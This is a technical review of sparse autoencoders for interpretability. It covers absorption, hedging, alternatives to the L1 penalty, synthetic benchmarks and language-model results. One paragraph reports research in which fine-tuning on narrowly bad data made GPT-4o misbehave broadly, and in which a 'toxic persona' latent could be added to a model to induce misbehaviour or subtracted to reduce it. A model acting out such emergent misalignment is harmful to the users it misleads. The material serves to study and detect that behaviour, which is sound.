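Reconstruction alone doesn't identify the features. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analyse an approximate loss for features so rare that they almost always occur one at a time. This loss is zero exactly when the encoder and decoder together return each true direction unchanged. When there are more latents than features, many solutions do this. In one of their examples with four features, the loss is close to zero even though none of the learned directions matches a true one.

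It is easy to construct such a case. Take two nonnegative features at right angles, a and b, and three latents:

$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad \max\Big(\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2},0\Big),\qquad \max\Big(\frac{b-a}{\sqrt2},0\Big)$$

The decoder reconstructs every input exactly, but all three latents depend on both features, and their decoder directions are at least 45 degrees from the true feature directions.

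Tang and colleagues analyse a loss without an L1 cost. Adding one in this example would favour the aligned code if the features are rare and independent, as in the earlier two-feature calculation. The proof shows why reconstruction error is poor evidence that an SAE has found the true features, but it doesn't show that an SAE with an L1 cost will miss them.

Training can also stall before the error reaches zero. In another example from Tang and colleagues, one latent responds equally to two features at right angles while a second latent is dead. A small change to only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't lower the error. They call this a partial minimum, and prove that one exists for every grouping of features onto latents that an encoder can produce, if at least one latent gets several features. A partial minimum is weaker than a local minimum, because changing the encoder and decoder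 together may still lower the error.

In this example, the live latent can rotate towards either feature without changing the total error. If its decoder column has length 1 and makes an angle θ with the first feature, the latent's summed activity over the two features is cos θ + sin θ, which is 1.41 at 45 degrees and 1 when the latent lines up with one feature. A small L1 cost would therefore make the latent monosemantic, though representing the other feature would still require the dead latent to become active again.

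### What L1 favours in a wide SAE

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, keeps L1 in the objective, with nonnegative latents and unit-length decoder columns. The paper derives conditions that any local minimum must satisfy if the codes are fully optimised. These conditions hold for any data, without assuming that the data have true features.

For two latents i and j, the main condition is that (1 − c)m lies between the lowest and highest values that j takes while i is off. Here c is the cosine between the latents' decoder directions, and m is the average activity of j over all inputs, where j's minimum activity is zero. Latents that vary freely while others are off easily meet this condition, which resembles range independence.

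A hierarchy of features fails the condition. If a labrador latent is always zero when the dog latent is off, the condition requires (1 − c)m = 0, so the two directions have to be identical. A dictionary with separate latents for "dog" and "labrador", both active on every labrador, therefore can't be a local minimum.

Suppose the directions for "dog" and "labrador" are at right angles and both features have strength 1. Using two latents gives an L1 penalty of 2, but a single latent that points along their sum gives a penalty of 1.41. The SAE can therefore lower its loss by using one latent for labradors and another for all other dogs. This is feature absorption, in which a latent for a specific feature replaces the latent for a more general one on some inputs. Feature splitting goes further and replaces the general latent with one for each breed.

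Extra latents create the same incentive for features without a hierarchy. Suppose cats and cars occur independently and their directions are at right angles. A third latent for "cat and car" lowers the L1 cost from 2 to 1.41 on every picture that contains both at strength 1. Dorrell shows that, with enough latents, a global minimum gives every input direction in the data its own latent. An L1 SAE that is too wide can therefore reach a lower loss by representing combinations than by representing the true features.

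Peng and colleagues' isometry condition avoids this outcome. The directions for "cat", "car" and "cat and car" aren't independent, so a dictionary that contains all three violates the condition. The ordinary L1 loss doesn't impose this restriction.

### Adding an L2 cost

When two directions nearly coincide, activity can move from one latent to the other with little effect on the loss. A small change in the input can then greatly change the best L1 code. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that a one-pass encoder can't follow such steep changes. In their account, training pushes the affected latents below zero, where a ReLU provides no gradient, and they stay dead.

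They propose an objective that statisticians call an adaptive elastic net:

$$\frac12\lVert x-Dz\rVert_2^2+\lambda_1\sum_i w_i|z_i|+\lambda_2\lVert z\rVert_2^2$$

The weight wᵢ is small for latents with high average activity and large for latents that are almost always silent. This reduces shrinkage in the latents that the SAE uses most. The L2 term limits how fast the best code can change. For a fixed dictionary and fixed weights, Chaudhry and colleagues prove that

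$$\lVert z(x_1)-z(x_2)\rVert_2\le\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2\lambda_2}}\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert_2$$

They set λ₂ to 0.0001 in their language-model experiments, which gives a factor of about 35. The bound applies to the code that minimises the objective, which the encoder may not find.

A second theorem shows that, in the limit of long training, an idealised version of the method keeps exactly the valid latents and removes the shrinkage due to L1. The proof doesn't need the usual condition that inactive directions overlap little with active ones. But it assumes that the running averages used to compute the weights converge to those of an ideal code, which already uses only the valid latents. Most of the result seems to me to follow from that assumption. The theorem also takes the dictionary as given, so it can't show that the learned directions are the true features.

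The L2 term can make latents less selective. Suppose an input contains one feature at strength 1, and a second latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature's direction. With λ₁ = 0.1 and equal weights of 1, L1 alone gives activations of 0.9 and 0. Adding λ₂ = 0.1 changes them to 0.72 and 0.06, so the second latent now responds to a feature that isn't its own. Chaudhry and colleagues use a much smaller λ₂, which weakens this effect.

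In their test on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, with about 128 active latents per input, 39% of the elastic-net SAE's latents were dead, compared with 80% of the TopK SAE's. But it explained only 47% of the variance in the activations, against 66% for TopK. They trained the TopK SAE without the extra loss that researchers usually add to revive dead latents, so the comparison probably overstates the elastic-net SAE's advantage on dead latents.

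### Checking the assumptions on real activations

Because we don't know a language model's true features, we can test these assumptions only indirectly, by checking whether the learned latents satisfy them. The theorem gives no support for an SAE that fails this check, but passing is weaker evidence because a wrong dictionary may pass too.

- **Overlap between directions.** For 32 active latents, the coherence guarantee requires a coherence below 1/63, or 0.016. Chaudhry and colleagues measured 0.96 to 0.99 in SAEs on Pythia-70M, and the Welch bound rules out anything below 0.041 for dictionaries of that size. It is more informative to look only at latents that respond to the same input. Nelson and colleagues take the 80 strongest and add up each one's squared overlaps with the other 79. The average was 0.18 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, while random directions would give about 0.10. A low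 average can still hide a few nearly identical pairs.
- **Number of active features.** The tied-weight theorem needs inputs with at most one feature. An SAE that uses dozens of latents per input is far outside this range, unless most of those latents are spurious.
- **Co-occurrence.** For each latent, find the other latent that is most often active on the same inputs, and compare that share with 1/√n. The number of latents can stand in for n, although the true number of features is unknown.
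- **Variety of combinations.** Check what values each latent takes while each of the others is off. Dorrell found no violations of the pairwise condition in about 14 million pairs from an SAE on GPT-2 small. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed French, German or computer code. The check therefore has to use the kind of text on which researchers want to interpret the latents. Passing it on the training text shows mainly that training optimised the loss well.
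- **Balance.** Compare how often latents are active and how strongly. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the simpler version of their method recovered far fewer features when half of them were less than 30% as common as the rest. Rare features that never got a latent won't show up in this comparison.
- **Error on individual inputs.** Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs with a hard limit on active latents must nearly agree if their codes are varied enough, their co-active directions overlap little and their error is small on almost every input. A low average error isn't enough for this.
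- **Accuracy of the encoder.** Keep the dictionary fixed, minimise the sparse coding objective separately for a sample of inputs, and compare the resulting codes with the encoder's. If they differ substantially, a theorem about the best code doesn't describe the latents that the SAE computes.

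## Sparse autoencoders on data with known features

Researchers can check an SAE directly if they make the data themselves. They choose the feature directions, decide how often and how strongly each feature occurs, and add up the active features to produce each activation vector. After training, they compare the latents with the known features. Such data also help researchers distinguish faults specific to the L1 penalty from those that any rule for sparse activity would have and those unrelated to sparsity.

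### Shrinkage

The simplest fault is shrinkage. In the earlier sparse coding example with a single unit, the L1 penalty lowered the activity by λ/2, or to zero if the unit's match was weaker than that. The same happens to a latent whose decoder column points in exactly the right direction. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a feature of strength 1 with λ = 1, where the latent's activity is 1/2 instead of 1. Every active latent loses the same amount, so weak features lose a larger share. At λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 loses 10%, a feature of strength 0.2 loses half, and any feature below 0.1 disappears.

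Shrinkage doesn't by itself make a latent mixed. In this example the latent still responds to one feature and points in the right direction. Only its size is wrong, so one possible fix is to correct the sizes after training. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) describes an early attempt at this by Wright and Sharkey, who fine-tuned an SAE without the sparsity penalty.

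*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* tested how much correcting the sizes of activations can achieve, by freezing the directions of an SAE trained with L1 on a small language model and learning only a new scale and offset for each latent. The shrinkage went away, but reconstruction improved much less than it did with a new design trained from scratch. The L1 penalty had probably also harmed the learned directions, which rescaling can't repair.

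### Absorption

L1 can also favour the wrong code when reconstruction is perfect, as in the earlier example of dogs and labradors. Let g be the direction of the general feature, "dog", and s the direction of the specific one, "labrador". On a labrador, the activations sum to 1.41 with one merged latent along g + s and to 2 with separate latents for g and s, so even a tiny λ favours the merged latent.

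The general latent has to switch off on labradors, or the merged latent would add to the cost instead of lowering it. The encoder can do this by subtracting the specific feature:

| | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder weights | g − s | 1.41 s |
| Decoder column | g | (g + s)/1.41 |
| Activation on another dog | 1 | 0 |
| Activation on a labrador | 0 | 1.41 |

The general latent's decoder column is still exactly the "dog" direction, but its encoder now detects "dog, unless it is a labrador".

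Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this fault and proved that L1 rewards it. In their proof, a fraction δ of the general feature moves into the specific latent's column, and the L1 cost falls steadily as δ goes from 0 to 1. The proof lets the column grow longer as it absorbs more, which exaggerates the saving. The conclusion still holds if every column has length 1. The cost of an input with both features is then

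$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

which falls all the way from 2 to 1.41.

Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on four features at right angles to one another in 50 dimensions. One feature occurred in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, an SAE with four latents and a small L1 penalty learned them perfectly. They then changed one of the rare features so that it occurred only together with the common one. The SAE learned the absorbing code for that pair and still represented the other two features correctly. Absorption lowers the pair's average L1 cost from 0.30 to 0.27.

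Counting features per latent can miss this fault. The general latent fires only when a dog is present, and the specific latent only when a labrador is, so both look monosemantic. But no latent fires whenever a dog is present. Used as a dog detector, the general latent would give few false alarms but miss many dogs.

Absorption can also be partial. A merged latent fixes the ratio between the two features, so it can't represent a change in only one of them. When Chanin and colleagues let the general feature's strength vary, the SAE used the general latent to make a small correction. With both features at strength 1, the specific latent's activation was 1.27 and the general latent's was 0.22, which matches the formula above with δ at about 0.78. When the general feature fell to 0.75, its latent did not activate.

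Absorption doesn't require the specific feature to always occur with the general one either. In another test, 5% of the specific feature's occurrences were without the general one. On inputs with both, the latents were at 1.05 and 0.67, which gives a δ of about 0.33. A merged column reconstructs the specific feature badly when it occurs alone, which probably limits how far absorption goes.

### Features without a latent of their own

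Absorption requires enough latents for both features. If there are too few, the SAE instead mixes a feature that has no latent into the latents of features that tend to occur with it. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this fault hedging.

They studied the smallest possible case, with two features at right angles and one latent. Ideally, the latent would represent one feature and ignore the other. What it learned depended on how the features occurred together:

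| Feature 2 occurs | The latent represents | Does a stronger L1 penalty help? |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of feature 1 | Feature 1 | No need |
| Only with feature 1 | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 | No |
| In 20% of inputs with feature 1 and 10% of the rest | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 | Yes, if it is strong enough |
| In 10% of inputs with feature 1 and 20% of the rest | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 | No |

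The L1 penalty helps only when mixing features makes the latent fire on more inputs. In the third row, a latent that includes some of feature 2 also fires when feature 2 occurs alone, and the penalty discourages that. In the second row feature 2 never occurs alone, and in the fourth row the latent subtracts it, so mixing doesn't make the latent fire on more inputs.

The incentive to mix comes from the reconstruction error. Suppose 30% of inputs contain feature 1 alone, 10% contain both features and the rest contain neither. If the encoder and decoder share one direction of length 1, at an angle θ from feature 1, the average squared error is

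$$0.3\sin^2\theta+0.1\,(1-\sin 2\theta)$$

A pure latent (θ = 0) has an error of 0.10, but the minimum error is 0.07, at about 17 degrees. If both features instead appear in 30% of inputs and feature 1 alone in 10%, the minimum is at about 40 degrees. In effect, the latent learns the direction with the largest average squared activation, much as principal component analysis does. Chanin and colleagues calculated this loss with and without an L1 penalty of λ = 0.1 and found the minimum at the same angle.

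When the features were only correlated, an SAE with two latents learned both correctly. Adding latents therefore reduces hedging but makes absorption possible wherever one feature depends on another. A language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents, and some of those features depend on others, so an SAE trained on a language model is likely to have both faults.

### Too few active latents

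Hedging can also occur in a wide SAE that has a latent for every feature but can't activate enough of them at once. Suppose an input contains two features at right angles, both at strength 1, and the SAE can activate only one latent. A latent aligned with one feature leaves an error of 1, while a latent halfway between the two reconstructs the input exactly.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty and let researchers set the average number of active latents directly. Their first dataset had five features at right angles to each other, with two active on average. One feature was correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an average of two active latents learned all five correctly. They then started an SAE at the correct solution but limited it to an average of 1.8 active latents. Training moved it away from that solution,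 and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the feature they were correlated with. This component was negative when the correlations were negative.

A second dataset had 50 features, again at right angles, with an average of 11 active:

| Average active latents | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent is affected by mixing |
| 11 | All features learned correctly |
| 18 | Many latents correct, others mixed |

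With five active latents, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true directions had an error of 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when the limit on active latents is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given number of active latents. If that number is too low, they would reject a perfect SAE in favour of one that mixes features.

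The same reasoning should apply to an L1 SAE, where λ indirectly controls how many latents are active. Raising λ to get purer latents can instead make them less pure once there are fewer active latents than active features.

Starting too sparse is also hard to recover from. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began training with 20 active latents and gradually reduced the number to 11, the SAE still learned the correct features. When they began with 2 and increased the number to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

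### Replacing the L1 penalty

The designs that replace L1 differ in how they limit activity, and therefore in which faults they can remove:

| Design | What limits activity | Shrinkage | Reward for absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | A penalty on summed activation | Yes | Yes |
| Gated | An L1 penalty on separate gate values | Removed | Yes |
| JumpReLU | A penalty on the number of active latents | Removed | Yes |
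| TopK and BatchTopK | A fixed number of active latents | Removed | Yes, if the number is too low for the true code |
| Nested | One of the above, applied to groups of latents | Depends on the limit | Reduced, but with more hedging |

A gated SAE separates the decision to activate a latent from the estimate of its size. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give each latent a gate value g and a size estimate m, which share an encoder direction but have their own scales and offsets. The activation is

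$$f_i=\begin{cases}\mathrm{ReLU}(m_i)&\text{if } g_i>0\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the loss is

$$\lVert x-\hat x(f)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i\mathrm{ReLU}(g_i)+\lVert x-\hat x_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(g))\rVert_2^2$$

The penalty applies to the gate values, so it no longer pulls the activations f down. The third term trains the gates to reconstruct the input too, through a copy of the decoder that this term can't change. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured shrinkage by calculating how much smaller the reconstructions were overall than they should have been. Gated SAEs showed almost no shrinkage, while L1 SAEs shrank their reconstructions, and more so at higher λ.

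The second and third terms together have the same form as the ordinary L1 loss, with the gate values in place of the activations. The calculation for dogs and labradors therefore applies to the gates, and merging the two features can still lower the sum of these two terms.

A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a threshold θ. If z is the encoder's output for the latent before thresholding, the activation is

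$$f=\begin{cases}z&\text{if } z>\theta\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With θ = 0.5, an output of 0.4 becomes 0 and an output of 2 stays at 2. The usual penalty is L0, and a smoothed version of the threshold provides a gradient. The penalty is the same for weak and strong activations, so it doesn't cause shrinkage. But absorption reduces the L0 penalty by a larger fraction than it reduces the L1 penalty. For a labrador, merging lowers the L0 penalty from 2 to 1, a 50% reduction, compared with 29% for L1.

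TopK SAEs drop the L1 penalty and keep only the k largest activations for each input. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch, so k is the average number of active latents per input, and some inputs can use more than others. Neither method has a penalty that absorption could lower, but absorption can still free one of the limited number of active latents for another feature.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE with 12 features and k = 2. One feature occurred in 40% of inputs, and a specific version of it occurred in 60% of those. Each of the other ten occurred independently in 15% of inputs. An input therefore had 2.14 active features on average, slightly more than the SAE could represent. With full absorption, the code needs an average of only 1.90 active latents. If k were 2.14 or more, both codes could reconstruct the data perfectly and the loss wouldn't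 favour either. The test shows that absorption can occur without an L1 penalty, but not that a TopK SAE's loss favours absorption when k is high enough.

Nested SAEs, also called Matryoshka SAEs, target absorption directly. They arrange the latents in order and require the first few to reconstruct the input alone, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents and Sₘ is their sparsity penalty, the loss is

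$$\sum_m\beta_m\Big(\lVert x-\hat x_m\rVert_2^2+\lambda S_m\Big)$$

The standard version sets every weight βₘ to 1. If "dog" is in the first group and "labrador" is not, the dog latent has to fire on labradors, because nothing else in its group can reconstruct them.

But a small first group is a narrow SAE, so it tends to hedge. For hierarchical features, hedging adds the specific features to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts them. Chanin and colleagues tried to cancel these effects by adjusting the weight on each group. Their data had one general feature and three specific ones, and the first group had a single latent. When that group's weight was very large, the latent mixed in the specific features, and when it was zero, absorption occurred. At 0.25, the SAE was nearly perfect. They also show that a single weight can't always balance every feature in a group, so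 this result may depend on how alike the three specific features were.

### Does the right sparsity level repair the damage?

Defenders of SAEs can argue that many of these faults come from poor settings. In the tests so far, SAEs learned correlated features correctly when they had enough latents and the right number were active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that the right number isn't always hard to reach. When they varied the penalty coefficient λ on a JumpReLU SAE, the average number of active latents tended to stay near the true value of 11 over a wide range.

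Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to look for the right number of active latents when the true features are unknown. Latents that mix features tend to share components, so their decoder columns overlap more. In the dataset with 50 features, this overlap, measured as the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of columns, was lowest at 11 active latents. They recommend the method mainly for ruling out numbers that are clearly wrong, since the minimum can be very broad on language models.

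These 50 features were at right angles in 100 dimensions, so they weren't in superposition. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) put 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. The features occurred independently, without hierarchies, and an average of 20 were active. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the data. The researchers counted a feature as recovered if some decoder column had a cosine similarity of more than 0.8 with it.

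| Design | Features recovered, all equally common | Features recovered, frequencies vary widely |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Nested | Almost none | 7–9% |

The correct average sparsity was not enough for an SAE to recover the features. The SAEs that recovered almost none of them still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations when all features were equally common. When feature frequencies varied, all four designs explained about 71%.

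TopK's success shows that an SAE can learn the features from these data, so the data probably don't explain why other SAEs failed. It also shows that an SAE doesn't have to match the sparsity of each input. When all features are equally common, most inputs contain between 11 and 29 of them, so TopK's fixed limit of 20 is usually wrong. BatchTopK can adapt to each input, yet it did far worse. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. The large difference between the two designs partly supports the defenders, but they would have to change more than the sparsity level.

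The recovery rates are higher when weighted by how often features occur. In the second test, features occurred in anywhere from about 0.0003% to 6% of inputs, and the SAEs recovered the most common ones almost exclusively. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. The TopK SAE therefore missed more than half of the features but only a very small share of their occurrences. This is little help to someone looking for a rare feature, such as one for a dangerous behaviour.

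The data were also unusually crowded, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions. A latent that reads along its own feature's direction therefore picks up interference almost half as strong as a typical feature. With that much interference, more silent features than active ones could appear to be present at full strength. The other three designs might do better on less crowded data.

Tang and colleagues built another synthetic test, the Linear Representation Bench, in which activations are made from nonnegative, rarely active features with directions of length 1. The example of near-zero error without a single correct direction comes from this benchmark. They also use it to test a fix called feature anchoring, which ties some of the learned features to known directions. Anchoring substantially improved recovery, but it requires knowing some of the correct directions in advance, and in that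 respect it is closer to supervised training than to a better sparsity penalty.

### A benchmark with 16,384 features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combines superposition, correlations and hierarchies in one dataset. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active per input. The most common features occur in up to 40% of inputs and the rarest in about 0.05%. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, where a child feature can occur only with its parent and never with its siblings, much as a dog can't be both a labrador and a poodle. Interference is about a fifth of a typical feature's strength, much less than in Korznikov and colleagues' data.

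The SAEs have 4,096 latents, because researchers expect SAEs on language models to have fewer latents than the model has features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five designs, each with averages of 15 to 45 active latents. They measured how closely the decoder columns matched true directions. They also measured how well each latent detected its best-matching feature, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with false alarms and misses.

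Nested SAEs had the best latents by both measures, although they reconstructed the data relatively poorly. Their F1 score peaked at about 0.88. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally well. Activating more latents reduced misses but increased false alarms, and no design came close to perfect detection at any number of active latents.

The SAEs that reconstructed the data best used matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and removes what each has explained before picking the next. But their latents matched the true features poorly, and when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the superposition, these SAEs reconstructed the data even better and recovered the features worse. A stronger encoder can apparently exploit accidental overlaps between directions. In Nelson and colleagues' synthetic test, picking directions one at a time made two SAEs agree much more closely, but the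 dictionaries were already trained and stayed fixed. This difference suggests that a stronger encoder helps once the directions are right, but can lead to worse directions when used during training.

SAEs with a standard L1 penalty did worst in some tests, but they matched the true directions better than any other design when the strength of each feature varied widely. More variation helped every design find the directions, perhaps because strong activations stand out from the interference. It also lowered every F1 score, because weak activations became harder to tell from noise. An SAE can therefore learn accurate decoder directions and still detect the features unreliably.

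Because the true features are known, the benchmark can also test the scores that researchers use when the features are unknown. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests these scores on 35 trained SAEs, a perfect SAE made from the true features, and three deliberately damaged SAEs, two with random weights and one with shuffled decoder columns. A score that measures feature recovery must rank the perfect SAE above the damaged ones.

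A sparse autoencoder that fails on synthetic data won't necessarily fail on a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess how many features there are, how strongly they correlate and how deep their hierarchies go. Real activations could be easier in some respects, or harder, since some real features may not be single directions.

Logistic regression probes, simple detectors trained with the correct labels, reached an average F1 score of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so missing information doesn't explain the low F1 scores. A probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold, as an SAE encoder does for each latent. An encoder could therefore detect these features almost perfectly, but training without labels doesn't find the right weights. With four times as many features as latents, latents mix features mainly because including part of a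 correlated feature improves reconstruction, and choosing a better sparsity level can't remove that advantage.

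## Sparse autoencoders on language models

On language models, where the true features are unknown, researchers judge the latents indirectly, and each measure supports a different claim:

| Measure | What a good score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | The latents together keep most of the activity | Whether any one direction is right |
| Accuracy of a written label | Someone can describe when the latent fires | Whether the network uses the latent, and what the label leaves out |
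| Detection of a named concept | The latent carries information about the concept | Whether the network uses that information |
| Effect of editing a latent | Its direction influences the output as predicted | Whether the direction is one feature or a mixture |
| Agreement between training runs | Training reliably reaches this solution | Whether the solution is correct |

### 4,096 latents from 512 neurons

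In 2023, Bricken and colleagues used an L1 penalty to decompose the activity of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model into 4,096 latents. One of the researchers rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The ratings covered weak activations as well as strong ones, because a mixed neuron often looks monosemantic to someone who sees only its strongest examples. On a scale from 0 to 14, the median was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons. A score of 0 meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what the neuron represented.

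They also had the language model Claude write an explanation of each unit from example texts. Claude then used the explanation to try to pick out the words that the unit made the model more likely to write next. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. An SAE is trained only on activations, not on their effect on the output, so a match between what activates a latent and what it makes the model more likely to write is independent evidence that the latent has a role in the model.

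One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent. Arabic script accounts for 98% of the tokens that activate it strongly and 25% of those that activate it most weakly. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding it at its maximum made the model write Arabic script. The neuron whose activity most closely matches the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. When Bricken and colleagues trained a second model from a different random start, its SAE had a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the original Arabic latent.

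Bricken and colleagues picked this example because Arabic script is easy to define, but even here latents match features only loosely. The latent does not fire on the common prefix "al-", where another Arabic latent fires instead. Replacing the layer's activity with the SAE's reconstruction kept 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, or 94.5% when the SAE had 131,072 latents. Bricken and colleagues did not think their latents were completely monosemantic, and suspected that some mixing of features remained in the weak activations.

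### Detection and editing

Some of the strongest later results concern behaviour that nobody had labelled in advance. Fine-tuning a language model on narrowly bad data, such as incorrect advice on one subject, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI used an SAE to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after such training, and found a latent linked to toxic characters. Adding the latent's direction to the original model's activations produced misbehaviour, and subtracting it from a fine-tuned model's activations reduced misbehaviour. The latent's activity also helped them predict which models would misbehave.

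This is better evidence than a label because it shows that the direction affects the output, but the direction could still be a mixture of features. If two features at right angles both cause misbehaviour, turning up a latent halfway between them changes each feature by 71% of the change in the latent. An experimenter could then get the full effect by turning the latent up a little further.

Edits can also show which latents take part in a computation. Marks and colleagues (2025), as described by Shi and colleagues, studied subject–verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M. Circuits of about 100 latents explained most of the model's behaviour, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half of it. But the latent circuits also included the SAE's reconstruction errors, which nobody had interpreted, and removing some of these severely disrupted the model. The circuits that Marks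 and colleagues interpreted were smaller and reproduced only about a fifth of the behaviour. Arora and colleagues later controlled agreement with about 100 neurons, so the advantage of latents may depend partly on how researchers choose the neurons.

### The value of a readable label

A latent with a high threshold fires only on inputs whose activation vectors point in roughly the same direction. A trained network tends to give similar vectors to similar texts, so the texts that activate the latent usually have something in common even if its direction isn't a true feature. This is one reason many different sparse codes can look meaningful.

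The usual tests of labels are also easy to pass. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, a language model describes a latent from up to 15 passages. Another copy of the model then uses the description to distinguish 50 passages that activate the latent from 50 random ones that don't. Suppose 1% of passages are about chemistry and a latent fires on half of them. With the label "chemistry", the judge classifies all 50 activating passages correctly and almost all the others, because only about one in 200 of those is about chemistry. The label scores over 99%, even though the latent misses half of the chemistry passages.

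Labels don't help in choosing between two codes if both are easy to describe. One SAE might have latents for "cat" and "car", and another for "cat without a car", "car without a cat" and "both". All five labels could be accurate. The L1 cost is lower with the three latents if the two directions are at right angles, but that doesn't show that the network treats "both" as a separate feature.

Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, show how much the usual training objectives leave undecided. They worked with vision models and added a direct reward for latents that respond to similar images. Their score for one latent is

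$$\frac{\sum_{n<m}a_na_ms_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}a_na_m}$$

where aₙ is its activation on image n, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m according to a separate network. Pairs of images count most when both activate the latent strongly.

For a BatchTopK SAE on the vision model CLIP, the reward raised the average score from 0.36 to 0.51, while the explained variance barely changed (0.786 to 0.781). A standard ReLU SAE improved less, from 0.38 to 0.43, and its explained variance fell more, from 0.73 to 0.70. In one example, a latent's strongest images showed polar bears with or without the reward, but without the reward its weaker images included sports and food. The reward depends on another network's measure of similarity, so the new latents aren't necessarily truer. But they are more coherent at almost the same reconstruction error, so training for sparsity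 and reconstruction alone had not made the latents as coherent as they could be.

### Splitting and curved features

Bricken and colleagues saw latents split as their SAEs got larger. This is evidence against a fixed set of units, since larger SAEs would eventually stop finding new latents if there were one. Their SAE with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. One of their larger SAEs had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

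They reply that splitting may show real detail. A latent for "the" in mathematical text raises the probability of words such as "denominator", while a narrower one for machine learning raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". The model's predictions differ between these contexts, so the finer latents aren't arbitrary. In this view, a small SAE summarises clusters of similar true features, and choosing exactly the right number of latents matters less. However, the splits don't form a neat tree, because some latents merge as others divide.

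This reply would be more convincing if splitting slowed down at some size. Shi and colleagues compare SAE-like methods with one that decomposes a network's weights instead of its activations. In a model with about 67 million parameters, the number of active weight components stayed at 6,500–7,000 when the researchers allowed eight times as many components. The number of active latents in transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, grew with the size of the dictionary. This suggests that some of the splitting comes from the SAE-like methods, though a stable count doesn't prove that the weight components are right.

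Some features also need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle and use such circles for sums like "two days after Monday". A single direction can't represent a circle, because a circle lies in a plane.

An L1 cost encourages an SAE to split the circle into one latent per day. Suppose the circle's radius is 1 and each decoder column has length 1. Four latents a quarter-turn apart can reconstruct every day exactly, with an average L1 cost of about 1.27. Seven latents, one pointing at each day, can also reconstruct every day exactly, with an L1 cost of 1. Each of the seven would look monosemantic, with a label such as "Tuesday". But the order of the days, which the arithmetic requires, would appear only in the angles between decoder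 columns, so someone reading the latents one by one would miss it.

An SAE can keep reducing its reconstruction error by splitting a continuous circular feature, such as the time of day, into more latents. If seven latents are evenly spaced around the circle and only the nearest is active, about 6.5% of the input's squared length is unexplained on average. With 14 latents, this falls to 1.7%. The larger SAE reconstructs the input better but hasn't found any new features. Shi and colleagues mention a real example of a curved feature, a model's count of the characters in a line of text.

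### Two runs on the same data

Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with different random starting weights on the same activations. For SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of latents had a counterpart in the other run. L1 SAEs were more consistent across runs than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. They concluded that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of a network's activity, but not a complete, universal list of its features.

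Two runs could disagree even if every latent in both were a true feature. For example, if the model had about 437,000 equally learnable features and each run learned a random 131,072 of them, the runs would share about 30% of their latents. In practice, features aren't equally learnable. Training tends to find common ones first, so those should appear in both runs. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether the unshared latents are mostly rare features.

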